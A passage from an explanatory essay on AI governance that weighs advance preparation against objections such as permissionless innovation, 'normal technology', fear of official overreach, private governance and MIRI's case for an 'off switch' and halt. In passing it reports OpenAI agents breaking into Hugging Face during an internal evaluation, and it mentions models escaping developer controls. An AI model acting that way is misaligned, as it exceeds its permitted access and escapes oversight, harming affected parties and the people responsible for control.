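OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training. It said it would do so once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but a company that loses money every week it waits has a strong incentive to decide that it is ready. A government that wanted to rely on such pauses would need to agree beforehand which safeguards are required and who outside the company checks them.

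### Why some plans fitted and others did not

South Korea's approval route worked because many different epidemics create the same need for a new test. British planners relied on a description of the virus, and Congress relied on a description of the recorder, and each description was wrong about something that mattered. SB 53 has elements of both approaches. A developer can use a general incident-response plan against dangers that nobody has listed, but must report an incident only if it meets the law's definition.

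General preparations are often less powerful, as mobilising institutions was in Mengesha and colleagues' pilot. A better inbox in Canberra would have helped with any kind of cyber incident, but it would not have kept the agent out of the portal. Governments therefore also need some specific measures, and have to accept a higher risk that these will not fit the event.

The AI cases also show that officials may not learn of an incident, which was much less of a problem for British and Korean health officials. A health ministry can learn of an epidemic from its own hospitals. With AI agents, most of the early evidence is in the developer's records. A response plan that begins when officials hear of an incident therefore also needs a way to make sure they are told.

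It helps to decide in advance how much certainty is enough to act. South Korea's rules let officials authorise a test before they had all the usual evidence. OpenAI had no such rule for warning other people, and waited about a month for more facts. Setting a deadline decides when to report before anyone is embarrassed or worried about being sued, and the first report can say that the facts are incomplete.

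These cases can't show how often plans succeed, because hardly anyone studies plans that worked adequately or were never needed. But the failures suggest an easy way to test a plan by changing its assumptions one at a time and seeing what still works. British planners could have asked what would happen if people without symptoms spread the virus. Australian officials could have asked how they would learn of a breach if the AI developer hadn't noticed it either.

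## What are the strongest arguments against preparing in advance?

Plans fail when officials guess wrong about what is coming. Some critics conclude that governments should plan less and leave developers alone until there is a real problem to solve. Others worry more about what officials would do with the powers they were given in advance. Some of the people who fear AI most think preparing to regulate it is too weak a response, because the only safe course is to stop developing it.

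### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a leading advocate of *permissionless innovation*, the view that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first. He contrasts it with the *precautionary principle*, under which regulators act against a possible harm before anyone has established that the technology causes it. He calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach in the institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*.

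Thierer argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) that engineers learn what is wrong with a product by building it, watching it fail and fixing it, so a rule that forbids the first attempt also prevents the later, safer versions. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody misses a product that never existed. Rules written in advance also miss the harms that nobody foresaw. He would rather rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection, which can deal with harms after they occur.

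He adds that governments rarely revisit their rules. In 2017 the consultancy Deloitte found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated, and 17 per cent had been updated only once. These figures suggest that a capability threshold may stay in place unrevised, even if its drafters expect later officials to update it. They don't show that most regulations are obsolete, since an old rule may still work well.

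Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that making a rule in the US now involves so many procedures and legal risks that agencies often avoid it. This is a problem for Winter and Bullock, who rely on agencies to keep the definition of a frontier model up to date. Dickinson also expects large companies to shape new rules to suit themselves. Even when they don't, they can afford to comply more easily than small companies can. After Mississippi required social media sites to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there, and its rival Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Dickinson thinks general law on fraud, negligence and contracts can handle most of what AI will do.

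Lawsuits have a limit, however, because a court cannot take more from a company than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss in court is at most $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million a year on prevention, although the public would gain from much more. Winter and Bullock also doubt that current liability law gives AI companies the right incentives, and want legislatures to start reforming it.

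Thierer makes an exception for extreme dangers. He accepts strict controls on autonomous weapons, for instance, and lists irreversible and catastrophic harms among those that can justify precaution. But he says critics must prove the risk with an analysis of costs and benefits. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". This is close to the "not yet" objection and has the same weakness, because the proof may come too late to act on.

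Thierer's case against licensing and detailed early rules doesn't extend to hiring people who can test models. He praises a draft framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology for aiming to respond to new risks as they emerge, and a government can do that only if someone is looking for those risks.

### The lesson of nuclear power

Thierer's most serious example of overregulation is nuclear power. He cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear technology in the US. Winter and Bullock largely accept this, and think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented. If so, excessive caution also did irreversible harm.

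There is dispute over how much of the cost was due to regulation. Neither Thierer nor Winter and Bullock separate its effect from other causes of expensive power stations, such as high interest rates and badly managed construction. American companies were also running commercial reactors by the late 1950s, and regulators added many of the costly requirements in the 1970s and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so those rules were for machines that already existed. The example is therefore better evidence that governments can make rules too strict and fail to relax them than that they wrote the rules too early.

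A legislature can guard against this by writing an expiry date into a conditional rule, or by stating which findings would remove a safeguard as well as which would trigger it. Most of the if-then commitments discussed so far specify only the trigger.

### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish inventing a method from the slower work of turning it into products and getting people to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American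 adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

One argument against preparing in advance is that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If experiences like this make organisations cautious, governments will have years to observe how AI affects medicine or employment before they need to respond.

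The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but thought that AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government powers, such as stopping a company from selling a model (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore gives governments more time to deal with lost jobs, but not necessarily with cyberattacks.

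Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting against attackers through *resilience*, which means making society better at preventing and absorbing harm. For example, hospitals can fix their software and companies can screen DNA orders, and these defenses help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is better than *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful models in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works, to the extent that it does, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals catch up with the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps research too.

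The US government tried something similar with encryption software. It imposed export controls, proposed that products include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restriction more than to preparation. They list measures that would help however AI develops, including transparency rules, technical staff in government, early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Winter and Bullock want much the same. Both pairs predict that a government without this capacity will end up taking harsher measures. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers who neglect resilience may be "forced to take extraordinary actions". They admit governments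 have neglected it, because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can order a restriction.

They also object to calculations that compare the cost of a programme with the probability of needing it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record, or a precise model, for AI catastrophes. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to present such a calculation as a measurement, but a government that decides not to prepare is also judging the odds.

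Their own answer is to choose policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their view of AI is wrong. The hardest case is open-weight models. Because wide access helps defenders, they want governments to promote these models, but to do so cautiously and be ready to change course. However, changing course would affect only future releases.

They also expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use rather than its development. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer was involved. One incident that caused no catastrophe doesn't refute their general view, but it counts against relying on slow adoption for protection.

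### Giving officials a hammer

An agency with new powers may look for chances to use them. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously, comparing such powers to hammers that lead regulators to "hallucinate nails". They answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposed measures don't let anyone punish or shut down a company. The second answer holds for hiring and testing, but less so for a power to demand documents, which an official could use to harass a company, and not at all for the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act.

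Responding faster can also weaken democratic control, because an agency that skips public consultation takes away people's chance to object. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic, such as the emergency state takeover of AI development that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted. But that takeover might never happen, whereas skipping consultation is certain to take away a chance to object.

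The more serious fear is *concentration of power*, that a small group could use its control of AI to escape the usual checks on its power. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) has made this fear more concrete. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

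In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act and declare Anthropic essential to national security or to label it a "supply chain risk", according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The government had previously used the label only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

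The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found Hegseth's two threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

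On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might fail when needed. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that was open about its restrictions.

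Even people who think the department was right about the contract have reason to be careful with broad powers. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to ask developers for safety reports, and less than three years later Hegseth threatened to use it to make a developer hand over its technology. But Winter and Bullock point out that in a real emergency, a government might need to remove a supplier or force a change to a model.

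Declining to write new AI laws would not have protected Anthropic, however, because the department used existing laws. A narrow law that states who may act, on what evidence and for how long could protect a company better than an old law that officials can stretch. Courts also need to be able to act quickly. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures after 27 days, but her final ruling took six months. As a separate safeguard, Winter and Bullock suggest banning officials from using AI systems that tests show would carry out illegal orders.

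### Leaving the checks to private bodies

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes relying on private governance "just as much, if not more than" government rules, as Winter and Bullock quote him. In his proposal, and in an earlier one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, private organisations set standards for developers and check that they comply, while a government office oversees those organisations. Private organisations can change their standards faster than an agency. They can also draw on the developers' specialists and may find it easier to use AI in their work.

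Winter and Bullock agree that private bodies should do most of the work for now. Their reservation is that developers who agree on excellent safety standards could not force an uncooperative company to follow them, even in an emergency. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack also depended on a company's goodwill. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish so much detail.

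Private governance doesn't remove the problem of trust in officials either. An office that can withdraw a private regulator's licence has influence over every company the regulator supervises. The more the system depends on that office, the more its staff need to understand AI, and building that expertise takes time. A government that took Ball's approach would therefore still need to prepare, though it would prepare different things.

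### The case for a halt

People who think AI could cause human extinction object to conditional rules for the opposite reason. Such rules let developers continue until a test reveals the danger, and by then it may be too late to stop. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, warns in its *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) that there may be no smaller disaster to alert people before a fatal one. The Hugging Face attack makes this objection harder to dismiss, since the agents did the damage during an evaluation, which is supposed to find dangers safely. A lower threshold and better containment would help, but a sudden jump in ability could still exceed any safety margin officials had calculated from past progress.

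A related suspicion is that radical optionality suits the industry. Taxpayers bear most of its cost, developers can keep building, and some leading companies have asked for audits. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway because, unlike an international ban, they can pass now. Legislators might, however, pass a reporting law and feel they have dealt with AI. California's experience is mildly reassuring, since OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

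MIRI's alternative is an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions that countries would need to stop dangerous AI development together. Countries would monitor the specialised chips used to train AI, restrict the publication of methods that need far fewer of them, and agree on how to deal with violations. MIRI expects this to take years and wants work to begin before countries agree on whether to use the switch. It then favours halting frontier development, possibly for decades, while still allowing narrower systems, such as those for medicine.

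*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the longer report by MIRI's technical governance team, compares this plan with three other paths. The table gives the team's ratings of the risks.

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to lead | High | Low | High | High |
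| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by a team that already believes superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably lead to extinction. The team also assumes that the halt works, though it concedes that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. The medium rating for lock-in reflects another real drawback, because whoever controls the switch has great power over everyone else.

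Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would make the world safer, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce a ban. MIRI partly agrees, saying that chip controls look promising today because the supply chain is fragile, but would be much less so if it expanded. If that is right, waiting would make it harder to build the ability to halt AI development.

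The idea has gained some support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, aimed at models that escape their developers' controls. These supporters may not want a halt, but MIRI's first step requires only support for having a way to stop.

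### What could settle these disagreements?

Better forecasts would resolve some of these disagreements. If everyone knew that AI would barely improve for 20 years, MIRI's case for stopping soon would lose its urgency, and so would much of radical optionality. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz also thinks that much of the argument about slowing AI down comes from different expectations of how fast it will improve. But Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is changing jobs slowly and still disagrees with them about its dangers. Their dispute depends more on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Researchers could investigate this by running cyber ranges with active defenders who also have the best models.

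Forecasts of AI progress would do little to settle the argument over the Department of War. People who expect officials to misuse broad powers will want to limit those powers however fast AI improves, and people who distrust AI companies will not want to leave safety to voluntary audits. The relevant evidence is how officials and companies have used their existing discretion. People who distrust both will find narrow powers, published criteria and independent courts more attractive than either a strong agency or self-regulation.

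The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh irreversible harm. Some scholars argue that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the stakes are potentially infinite on both sides. The comparison then depends on how likely each outcome is.

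Suppose that a halt would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent, but that continued progress would cut the risk of an equally terrible pandemic from 3 to 1 per cent. Simply adding the two risks gives 4 per cent with the halt and 3 per cent without it, so the halt makes things worse. If AI would cut the pandemic risk only to 2.5 per cent, the total without the halt rises to 4.5 per cent, and the halt is better. If, as MIRI believes, continuing would probably lead to catastrophe, a halt that worked would be better under almost any estimate of what AI could prevent.
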